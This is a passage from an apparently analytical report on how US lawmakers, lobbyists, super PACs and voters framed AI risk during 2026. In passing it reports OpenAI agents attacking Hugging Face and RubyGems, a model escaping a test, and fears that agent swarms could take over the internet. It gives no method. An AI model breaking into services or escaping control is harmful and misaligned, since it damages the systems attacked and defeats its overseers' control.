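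Coxon may not be responsible for all of this, because much else happened that week. On September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. News followed that OpenAI agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before the Hugging Face attack. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet. An event study that used September 8 as its date would measure the combined effect of all these events. Only the effect in the first two or three days can plausibly be attributed to Coxon and the colleagues who backed him.

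### Trump's replies

On September 10, a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He did worry about what would happen "if we don't win AI", and estimated that the United States led China by about a year. Three days later he said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns about AI (CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026)).

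On September 14, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX". He put it in the same category as climate change, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. In *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, Edelson (2026) quotes more of the posts, including "Whoever wins AI — wins!" and a plea not to kill "the Golden Goose".

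Trump answered a warning about loss of control with the competition and innovation frames. But he also boasted of "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies" and claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things, which implies that he saw some danger. He objected more to other people's limits on AI than to limits in general.

Johnson made the argument more calmly, telling CNN that if Congress rushed into emergency regulation, "we will lose the race to China". Two days later he also linked the alarm to the election. "We're 49 days out from an election," he said. "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up." He took Trump to mean only that people would not all be dead in ten years.

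Many Republicans didn't accept the word "hoax". More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's a real thing." Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota spoke about public opinion, calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier".

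*Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026), published by the conservative site RedState only the day before, had found a "happy consensus" among Republicans. Neither outlet counted the whole party. A dozen or so Republicans is a small fraction of those in Congress, and they were answering a reporter's question about the president's words. Someone can also take AI risk seriously without fearing a loss of control. But Republicans seldom contradict Trump on the record in such numbers, so their answers are better evidence than a routine press release.

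### Warnings as a sales pitch

Other Republicans asked what the companies stood to gain from saying alarming things. Cruz complained of "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that they were asking the government for rules that would lock in their dominance and keep out new competitors. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses had asked him for regulation because they didn't want competition. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". All three spoke to Raw Story for *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026). Stan reported that Senator Bernie Moreno's attack on Amodei in October came shortly before Anthropic was due to go public.

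The suspicion crossed party lines. Wimbish and Dayen thought Amodei's proposal that the biggest companies coordinate a slowdown looked like the start of a cartel. They also suggested that the companies might really want to slow down because of their heavy spending rather than for safety.

These critics have a point about the executives. An expensive rule hurts a small company more than a large one, and Amodei and Altman ran two of the largest AI developers. But the argument is weak against Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity when he left. The companies didn't all want the same rule, either. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic was skeptical of them. Trump's version of the argument also contradicts Cruz's. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for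 regulation that would bankrupt them, whereas Cruz thought regulation would make them rich.

A company can profit from a rule against a real danger, so its motive doesn't settle whether its warning is true either. Some of the skeptics seemed to partly accept this. Budd opposed a slowdown because China wasn't slowing down, but he wanted the companies' engineers to concentrate on safety. Scott said that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill their families.

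### From October to December

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill. Senator John Kennedy's bill for an AI kill switch had stalled by September 17. The House then left to campaign. Birkland's theory suggests that attention would fall at this point, because the shock was over and House members had gone home.

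Talk of losing control probably fell from its September peak, but it didn't disappear. In November, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote about AI that finds software flaws, the same misuse frame that Mythos had prompted in April. After the election, Sanders declared a national emergency over AI and told CNN that senators were "beginning to wake up", as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sanders has an interest in saying so, since he has been trying to alert them, but other evidence supports his claim. In the first days of December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at several hearings, and introduced or revised bills that would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Democrats were still on the subject a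 month after the vote, according to a December 4 Associated Press headline, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

This is moderately good evidence against Johnson's suggestion that members raised the alarm for the campaign, since they would then have had less reason to keep it up in December. But Democrats had promised in September to take up AI in the next Congress, so some of the activity was preparation for January. Hearings with a chipmaker also increase attention to AI, whether or not anyone mentions a loss of control.

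Later news also makes it hard to say how long the September shock lasted. In early December, the National Security Agency was urging immediate improvements to cryptography after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. An oil spill is a single event, after which Congress either acts or moves on, but AI companies kept supplying new reasons to worry. Steady attention in December could therefore have come from the latest news as easily as from memories of Coxon.

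The administration's actions changed more clearly than its language. By December, a White House group called the SI Force had given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. Less than three months earlier, Trump had called a high-IQ president the only guardrail AI needed. Politicians often express alarm and then do little, but this administration had mocked the alarm and was now acting as if at least some of it were justified.

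### New voices or louder ones?

The people who spoke most plainly about losing control in September had mostly done so before. Lieu signed the extinction statement in 2023 and said on July 15 that he was "still freaked out by AI" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called Sanders one of the few members who had consistently sounded the alarm. When Coxon's post appeared, Sanders quoted it to support the ban he had proposed the previous week. Birkland's theory predicts that an advocate with a proposal ready will do this, and Sanders gained a larger audience without changing his message.

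Kennedy is a clearer case of conversion. In 2023 his worst case was a "berserk wing" of the AI community. In September 2026 he spoke of "the Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like "an independent species" and "no longer work for us". His fear had shifted from people doing the killing to machines having their own aims. Hawley's turn toward "rogue" models is a milder case. Both men are Republicans who had been thinking about AI for at least three years, so they were already receptive to the news.

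Most of the others who spoke up in September drew attention to AI risk without clearly adopting the loss-of-control frame. Some, like Kelly, asked for seriousness, and others, like Tillis, rejected the word "hoax". Repeating the January search would show how many members have come to take AGI seriously. Without that, the most reasonable reading is that the number of members talking about AI danger rose sharply, the number talking about loss of control rose less, and a small group still did most of the talking about loss of control.

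### Why September and not April?

Members of Congress responded differently to three kinds of AI news in 2026. News of a new capability, Mythos, mainly led them to talk about hackers and China. Astra prompted no comparable response except from Sanders, who was already citing an attack by other OpenAI models. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere led more members to describe the AI itself as the danger, though five Democratic senators discussed them mostly in terms of competition. Coxon's warning increased attention the most, even though it disclosed no new capability or attack.

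One explanation is that members choose a frame according to who appears to threaten them: a Chinese company with DeepSeek, a hacker with Mythos, and the model itself with Hugging Face. An insider's warning is also easier to interpret than a technical announcement, because a member doesn't need to understand software flaws to react to an engineer who says that his colleagues expect to kill everyone.

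But the order of events mattered too. Coxon spoke after the summer's break-ins had made his claim more believable, when Congress was about to return from recess and an election was eight weeks away. Other safety researchers had quit AI companies over the risks before him, Reuters noted, but earlier warnings had not drawn as large a reaction in Congress. Members could also imagine losing control of AI without the 2026 news, since several had talked about it at the House hearing on China in June 2025. If Coxon had posted the same words in March, before Mythos and Hugging Face, Sanders and Lieu would probably have quoted him, but the president might never have been asked about it.

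## Do lobbying and campaign money change what officials say?

The effect of lobbyists and donors on what officials say is much harder to detect than the effect of news about a runaway AI model. The news reaches every member of Congress on the same day, but lobbyists and donors choose whom to approach, and they often choose people who already agree with them.

Lobbying and campaign money could change how officials talk about AI in four ways. First, lobbyists supply information and wording. A busy office may take a statistic, a question for a witness or a whole paragraph from them. A researcher could look for this by checking whether phrases from lobbying documents, such as OpenAI's September 2026 email urging congressional offices to pass safety legislation, later appear in members' speeches.

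Lobbyists and their clients also seek access, meaning time with members and aides. The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit that Google and Amazon partly fund, has flown congressional aides to industry-guided tours of Google, Meta, Palantir and other companies, according to the news site Sludge (2026). Its founders are Democratic fundraising consultants. Access leaves little public record, since tours like these have no published transcripts. If access changes what officials say, offices that sent aides should start to sound more like the host companies, compared with similar offices that sent none.

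If campaign money rewards a member, the member should start using new language after the money arrives. Money can also work as a threat, and its only effect may then be silence, because a member who sees a colleague attacked for supporting regulation can stop mentioning it.

Finally, donors can help elect people who already talk the way the donors would like. This is a composition effect, where the mix of statements changes because different people are speaking. A member who stays silent out of fear also counts as a composition effect when we measure the share of statements taking each position, because that member's statements are missing from the total.

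### Counting the lobbyists

The consumer group Public Citizen searched lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles. It found that 3,570 people lobbied on these subjects in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. Its press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, puts the growth at nearly 170 percent. The full report, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), also gives a figure of 265 percent.

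Both figures are right. The lower one counts individual lobbyists, while the higher one counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. These pairings rose from 1,672 to 6,110. The lower figure is better for judging how many people are lobbying, and the higher one for judging demand for their services.

Neither figure measures how much work each lobbyist did on AI. A lobbyist who spent the year on hospital payments and mentioned AI in one filing counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. The search also missed anyone who lobbied for data centers but wrote only "energy infrastructure" in their filings. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

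Tanglis and O'Grady write that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their data can't support that, because they counted lobbyists but didn't study what the lobbyists asked for or whether officials listened. The timing also suggests that lobbyists at first followed Congress rather than led it. The number of lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose by two thirds in 2023, when ChatGPT had already given senators a reason to hold hearings.

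OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to figures from the nonprofit Issue One in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much. Anthropic has asked for more regulation than its rivals, so more lobbying by AI companies doesn't necessarily mean officials will use the innovation frame more.

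### The super PACs

Campaign money also comes from companies that disagree with each other.

| Group | Main known backers | What it wants | Where it spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws | Federal races, through Think Big (Democrats) and American Mission (Republicans) |
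| Public First | Anthropic; most other donors are undisclosed | Stronger safeguards, and state laws left in place unless Congress passes a comprehensive law | Federal races, through Jobs and Democracy (Democrats) and Defending Our Values (Republicans) |
| Meta's groups | Meta, with Google in one case | A say in state AI policy | State races, including in Texas and California |

The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders had given Leading the Future's network $125 million by the end of the campaign, according to federal filings reviewed in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). By April, the network had announced raising more than $140 million from all donors (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the other network,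 on the condition that the money not go to elections. AI money in state races had reached more than $20 million by August, most of it from Meta and Google, according to a Tech Oversight Project count reported in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Public records are incomplete for both sides. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations, hiding which firms made the advertisements (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

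### What 7,300 emails can show

The best experiment on how advocates reach legislators on AI is by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each office received one of six messages at random. The message told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only described the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. The competition story was about rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

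The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control message and stories raised it by 34 percent, and concludes that the two worked equally well. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded (an invented figure), about 134 of every 1,000 would have responded to a story. The competition version did as well as the ethics version in both parties.

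But people can click on a message without adopting its frame. A legislator might open the story about Williams to argue with it, and an aide might open it and never mention it to anyone. Schiff and Schiff measured attention to an email and did not examine what the offices later said about AI. The summary of Schiff's dissertation states that advocates can use narratives to "influence legislators about AI policy", but clicks and sign-ups can't establish that.

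The experiment found that neither frame gave advocates an advantage in 2021. It also found more engagement in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, which suggests that advocates have their best chance with legislators who are new to the subject. Most members of Congress were new to it in 2023, and many still were in 2026. But a lobbyist who visits every week may have a much larger effect than one email, or a smaller one if the office knows who is paying the lobbyist.

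An experiment that measured positions would come closer to answering the question. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reports several in a state legislature. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he randomly assigned legislators to receive information about a bill and observed how it changed their positions. Researchers could do the same with briefings on AI and then code the legislators' later speeches by frame.

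Researchers would also have to track the legislators' close colleagues. The same interview describes research on legislators who moved to a new committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. If language spreads the same way, a lobbyist who persuades one well-informed member may change what several others say without meeting them. A comparison of lobbied and unlobbied offices would then understate the effect.

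### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future funded one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First's groups supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with ads that took opposite positions on President Trump. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

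The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most ads from AI super PACs did not explicitly mention AI, at a time when polls showed most voters were skeptical of it. The ad for Gober came closest to doing so when it referred to technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". An ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, promised to "promote and advance American innovation". Voters could watch either ad without learning that the AI industry had paid for it.

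Leading the Future mostly left messaging about AI to its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which planned to spend millions of dollars on ads for the industry's legislative agenda (Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025)). By May 2026 both groups were promoting AI's economic benefits to voters, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). So the industry promoted the innovation frame, but mostly kept it separate from its support for candidates.

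An ad about MAGA gives a candidate no new language for AI and no evidence that voters like the industry's language, which counts against the idea that campaign ads change how officials describe AI. The candidate may still feel obliged to whoever paid for the ad. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Texas Tribune that candidates notice who spends on their behalf, and that officials "may be afraid of making them angry".

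### Making an example of Alex Bores

The threat was most visible in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores ran in the Democratic primary. As a state legislator, he had helped write the RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Leading the Future's side spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One early attack ad did talk about AI, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

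Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who had cosponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety but did not attract the same attacks. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but Lasher's message on AI was much the same. Leading the Future's ads simplified its position. The group supported the RAISE Act once the governor had secured weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) explains. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

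Molly White, who runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, told NPR that one new member would have little effect on regulation, and that the purpose of the spending was to warn other candidates. She said whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat". Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model.

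There is little sign that the threat made candidates quieter about regulating AI after June. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that candidates who wanted safety regulation were "far from silenced", and that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue. Bores also said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In September dozens of members demanded action on AI, although Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend against them. Some others may have kept quiet because of the money, but their silence would look the same as indifference.

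### From primaries to safe seats

By October the super PACs had pulled back. According to an analysis of federal records and race ratings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". That is plausible, but super PACs also have reason to focus on primaries, which cost less to influence and decide who represents safe districts.

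Their opponents, meanwhile, were willing to talk about the industry. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One of the new ads attacked Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, for having an AI super PAC's support. The group campaigns against the big technology companies, and its count is broad, including ads about tax breaks and billionaires as well as AI. But even a much lower count would mean that candidates might now have to explain AI money spent on their behalf.

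Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the AI and crypto super PACs, taken together, won every safe race they entered, but most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. White's tracker counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party. A group can raise its success rate as high as it likes by backing candidates who can't lose. By the end of June, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only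 one had lost, but that record doesn't show how many of them needed the group's help.

The groups interpreted their results differently. In the spring, Leading the Future's co-strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had allowed it to expand. After November, Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though many of the Republicans it backed had also lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Democrats did well nationally and won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so a Republican's defeat is weak evidence either way about the effect of AI money.

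Campaign money spent in a safe seat can't do much to change who wins. It makes more sense as a way to earn goodwill from candidates who will be in Congress anyway. Any influence it has will show in what those members say and do from January 2027.

### Influence or kindred spirits?

Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that the AI groups were giving to candidates who already agreed with them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," he said. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley thought the money would "absolutely" influence what Congress decides about AI. They disagree about whether the money changes officials' positions, but both statements could be true, since choosing who sits in Congress also affects what it decides.

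The Texas candidates' statements give Roberts's view more support, because candidates with opposing funders all framed AI as a competition with China. Jace Yarbrough, who received almost $130,000 in help from Leading the Future's Republican arm, warned that tying "our own hands on energy" would give China the advantage. Republican leaders were saying much the same before the super PAC existed. Allred and De La Cruz, whom the rival network supported, wanted to restrict chip exports, Allred explicitly to win the AI race with China.

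Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican, had about $234,000 in support from Public First's network, which defends state AI laws. Yet she called for uniform national rules and praised Trump's legislative framework, which asks Congress to override many of those laws. If the support was meant to influence what she said, it doesn't appear to have worked.

Timing also suggests that the super PAC Leading the Future wasn't the origin of the Republican position on state AI laws. Ted Cruz tried to limit those laws through the Senate's budget bill in the summer of 2025, and the Senate removed his provision before the super PAC launched that August. The timing doesn't rule out ordinary lobbying, which could have come earlier.

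A before-and-after comparison can miss the influence of money that candidates hope to receive. They can put an industry-friendly page about AI on their websites before anyone donates. Researchers would then see no change after the donation and conclude that donor and candidate had always agreed. To detect this influence, researchers would need dated copies of the websites from before August 2025, when the first of the big AI super PACs appeared, and any questionnaires that these super PACs sent to candidates.

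Close elections could help to measure selection. Researchers could compare the language of members who barely won with industry support with that of members from similar seats who barely beat an industry-supported candidate. Luck largely decides very close races, so a consistent difference would show how much electing industry-supported candidates changes what Congress says. However, White's tracker, *Election results*, listed only 16 competitive general election contests with crypto or AI money, and most of them were probably not close enough for this comparison.

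The most useful evidence on whether money influences sitting members would come from a funder's unexpected arrival or departure. Suppose a super PAC promised to support ten similar members but ran out of money after supporting five. If those five began to use the innovation frame more than the other five, existing agreement with the super PAC's views couldn't explain the difference. Members who announce their retirement offer a weaker test. They no longer need campaign money, but they may still want a job in the industry.

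No study has yet done any of this for AI in Congress. The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence that money changes what individual members say, and it comes mostly from primaries. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober in his primary. Officials can also influence companies, as when Altman changed his testimony to suit a new government.

### Donors who worry about AI

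Industry allies and some critics of the technology companies similarly accuse rich donors of using their money to make Congress fear an AI catastrophe. Their main target is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely finance. It has funded AI safety groups and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices as fellows. Critics say these fellows steer attention toward the risk of losing control of AI and away from bias and other present harms. They also point out that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which could benefit from rules that smaller companies find hard to meet.

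The charge should be examined in the same way as the one against industry. A fellow writes memos and questions from inside the office, which is the most direct way to influence an official through information. A program that attracts people who worry about catastrophe will tend to supply offices with staff who mention it, even if no one tells them to.

Google, Microsoft and other technology companies have also helped to pay for AI fellows in key Senate offices, through a science nonprofit (Bordelon, 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*). That doesn't answer the complaint about philanthropy, but it does mean outside funding alone can't explain why an office would prefer one frame over another.

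Defenders of fellowships reply that Congress has few other places to find expertise. Many of the people who understand AI best work for companies with a stake in the rules, at salaries Congress can't match, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Nvidia, for example, has many chip experts, but it also sells chips. This is a good argument for paying specialists from outside the industry, but a weaker one for the claim that they have no influence, because they are placed in Congress to have influence.

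Selection is a problem here too, since an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI. Researchers could compare offices that received a fellow with those that applied but didn't get one, and check whether the language changed back after the fellow left.

The events of 2026 are consistent with this money having a modest effect. Safety donors had been funding groups in Washington for years, but calls for action surged within days of Jacob Coxon's warning, much faster than any fellowship program could place people. Fellows and advocates may have had memos ready, but they had offered much the same advice before the break-ins at Hugging Face, when far fewer members were repeating it.

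## Do voters and elections change what officials say?

Voters decide elections, so an official who wants to keep the job has good reason to find out what worries them and talk about it. It's hard to show that this has happened with AI, because officials and the public follow the same news and may start to worry at the same time without either having listened to the other.

### Who follows whom?

Schiff's study, which covers 2017 to 2019, is the most careful attempt to find out. He collected the 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned "artificial intelligence". He treated the newspaper as a rough guide to the national mood. He searched every text for keywords from three dictionaries, one for each of his frames, so a text could count toward several frames or none.

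| | Texts about AI | Ethics frame | Innovation frame | Competition frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Tweets from Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because an article has far more room for a keyword than a tweet does, so changes within each group are more informative than differences between groups. In Congress, the share of AI tweets using the ethics frame rose from almost zero in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking the innovation frame, which usually appeared in 20 to 50 percent. The share using the competition frame rose from almost zero to about a quarter. Among the public, the share using the ethics frame rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent, so members of Congress probably didn't get their interest in ethics from people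 who tweeted about #AI.

To test for influence, Schiff examined whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. He used time-series models, which account for how each week's number depends on the weeks before it, so that a long rise in everyone's interest in AI would not be mistaken for influence.

When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how far a number typically is from its average), members of Congress posted 1.49 more tweets about AI that week, a 22.4 percent increase over Schiff's baseline of 6.66 a week. The p-value was 0.003, meaning that if the two were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about three times in 1,000. A similar rise in tweeting by Congress went with only 2.4 percent more public tweets.

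Public tweets that used the innovation frame were associated with 20.2 percent more innovation tweets from Congress (p = 0.015). The increases for the ethics frame (13.1 percent, p = 0.149) and the competition frame (3.7 percent, p = 0.733) were not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Tweets from the same week can't show who spoke first, so Schiff ran another model that included the public, Congress and the newspaper together and accounted for the previous two weeks. Public tweeting explained about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI, while Congress had no such influence on the public. Models that followed individual members gave similar results, with larger effects among members who were already active on social media and on AI.

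Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress in attention to AI, but that members seem to respond only when people talk about AI's economic side. The first conclusion is reasonable. The second is weaker, because the effect for the ethics frame missed the usual threshold for statistical significance but may not be zero. The estimated effect was 0.26 extra tweets a week for the ethics frame and 0.46 for the innovation frame, and his p-values imply a margin of error of nearly 0.4 tweets for each. These margins are too wide to show that the public influences one frame more than the other.

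The weekly numbers were also very small. Members of Congress averaged fewer than three tweets each about AI in three years, so one busy office could change a week's total. Schiff's baseline looks low, too. Over three years, 1,477 tweets come to about 9.5 a week, and 1.49 extra tweets would be a rise of about 16 percent over that average.

A larger problem is that people who tweet about #AI aren't a good stand-in for voters. Many of them build AI, sell it or follow it closely, and some can't vote in the United States. Schiff thinks this probably explains why they talked so much about innovation. His models also leave out events such as product launches and news stories, so the people tweeting and members of Congress may have been reacting to the same event. He cites research by Barberá and colleagues on 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress, although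 more attentive groups such as a party's supporters had a modest influence.

The study's data end almost three years before ChatGPT came out, when few voters had reason to think about AI. Schiff's models also don't account for elections, though the 2018 midterms fell in the middle of the period he studied. His work is good evidence that Congress paid attention to AI when an interested part of the public did, but it can't show what happens when a member's own constituents are angry.

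### What voters thought by 2026

By 2026 many voters were worried about AI. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In Quinnipiac's March poll, seven in ten expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Among Americans under 30, 66 percent had used a chatbot, yet 55 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 31 percent in 2021, according to a summary of Newsweek's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026).

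A July poll also found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for government-designed tests of AI (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*). Polls like this probably overstate the demand for regulation, because respondents give up nothing by approving of a safety test. But they mean that a candidate from either party could call for rules without much fear of offending voters.

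All of these polls came before Jacob Coxon's warning in September, except perhaps the one of young people. So the public was uneasy about AI before most members of Congress were calling for urgent action. That order fits officials following voters, but it also fits both groups reacting to the same news at different speeds.

### From extinction to electricity bills

When candidates raised the dangers of AI in the fall of 2026, they mostly talked about electricity bills. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, Newsweek reported. In Ohio, former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown was challenging the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. Brown ran an ad saying that one of the world's largest data centers was going up in Wood County because Husted "gave away $2.5 billion to these out of state corporations and billionaires".

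In Entman's terms, the ad defines the problem as public money lost to rich outsiders, names Husted as the cause and offers an obvious remedy. The argument hardly depends on AI and would work nearly as well against a subsidized stadium. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption", and that voters had watched builders get tax breaks while their own utility bills rose.

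Campaigning on electricity bills and tax breaks is sensible because voters can check their own bills and a candidate can blame an opponent for a tax break. It is much harder to blame a particular congressman for an AI model that escaped from a test at OpenAI.

Jobs came up as part of a more general unease. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas, Michigan and several House districts, told a webinar that he had heard voters ask who would benefit from a fast-changing economy (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). He said they felt that the world was spinning faster and "less and less in their control", but weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, added that AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks had made people more anxious. Children, whom senators had brought up with Sam Altman in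 2023, got less attention than power bills in post-election accounts of the campaign.

Republicans had a harder time talking about data centers because the president was promoting them. In August Trump wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Husted instead sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have kept consumers and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, and Husted lost his election.

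His case fits the prediction that members who face voters will turn to everyday harms. He may have been worried about power bills anyway, but Newsweek described the bill as a last-ditch effort by congressional Republicans to improve their position on AI. The Senate's schedule reflected the same priority. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, even as some people warned of an existential threat.

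### What the midterms can show

On November 3, Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points and took control of both chambers. They flipped more than 40 House seats, including some that had once looked safely Republican, according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026). They also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the winners had taken a hard line on data centers in their platforms.

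Voters also decided 41 local ballot contests on data centers, and the side that opposed development won 40 of them. A town is most likely to hold such a vote after residents have organized against a project, so the results are better evidence of opinion in those towns than in the country as a whole, though they are consistent with the Gallup poll.

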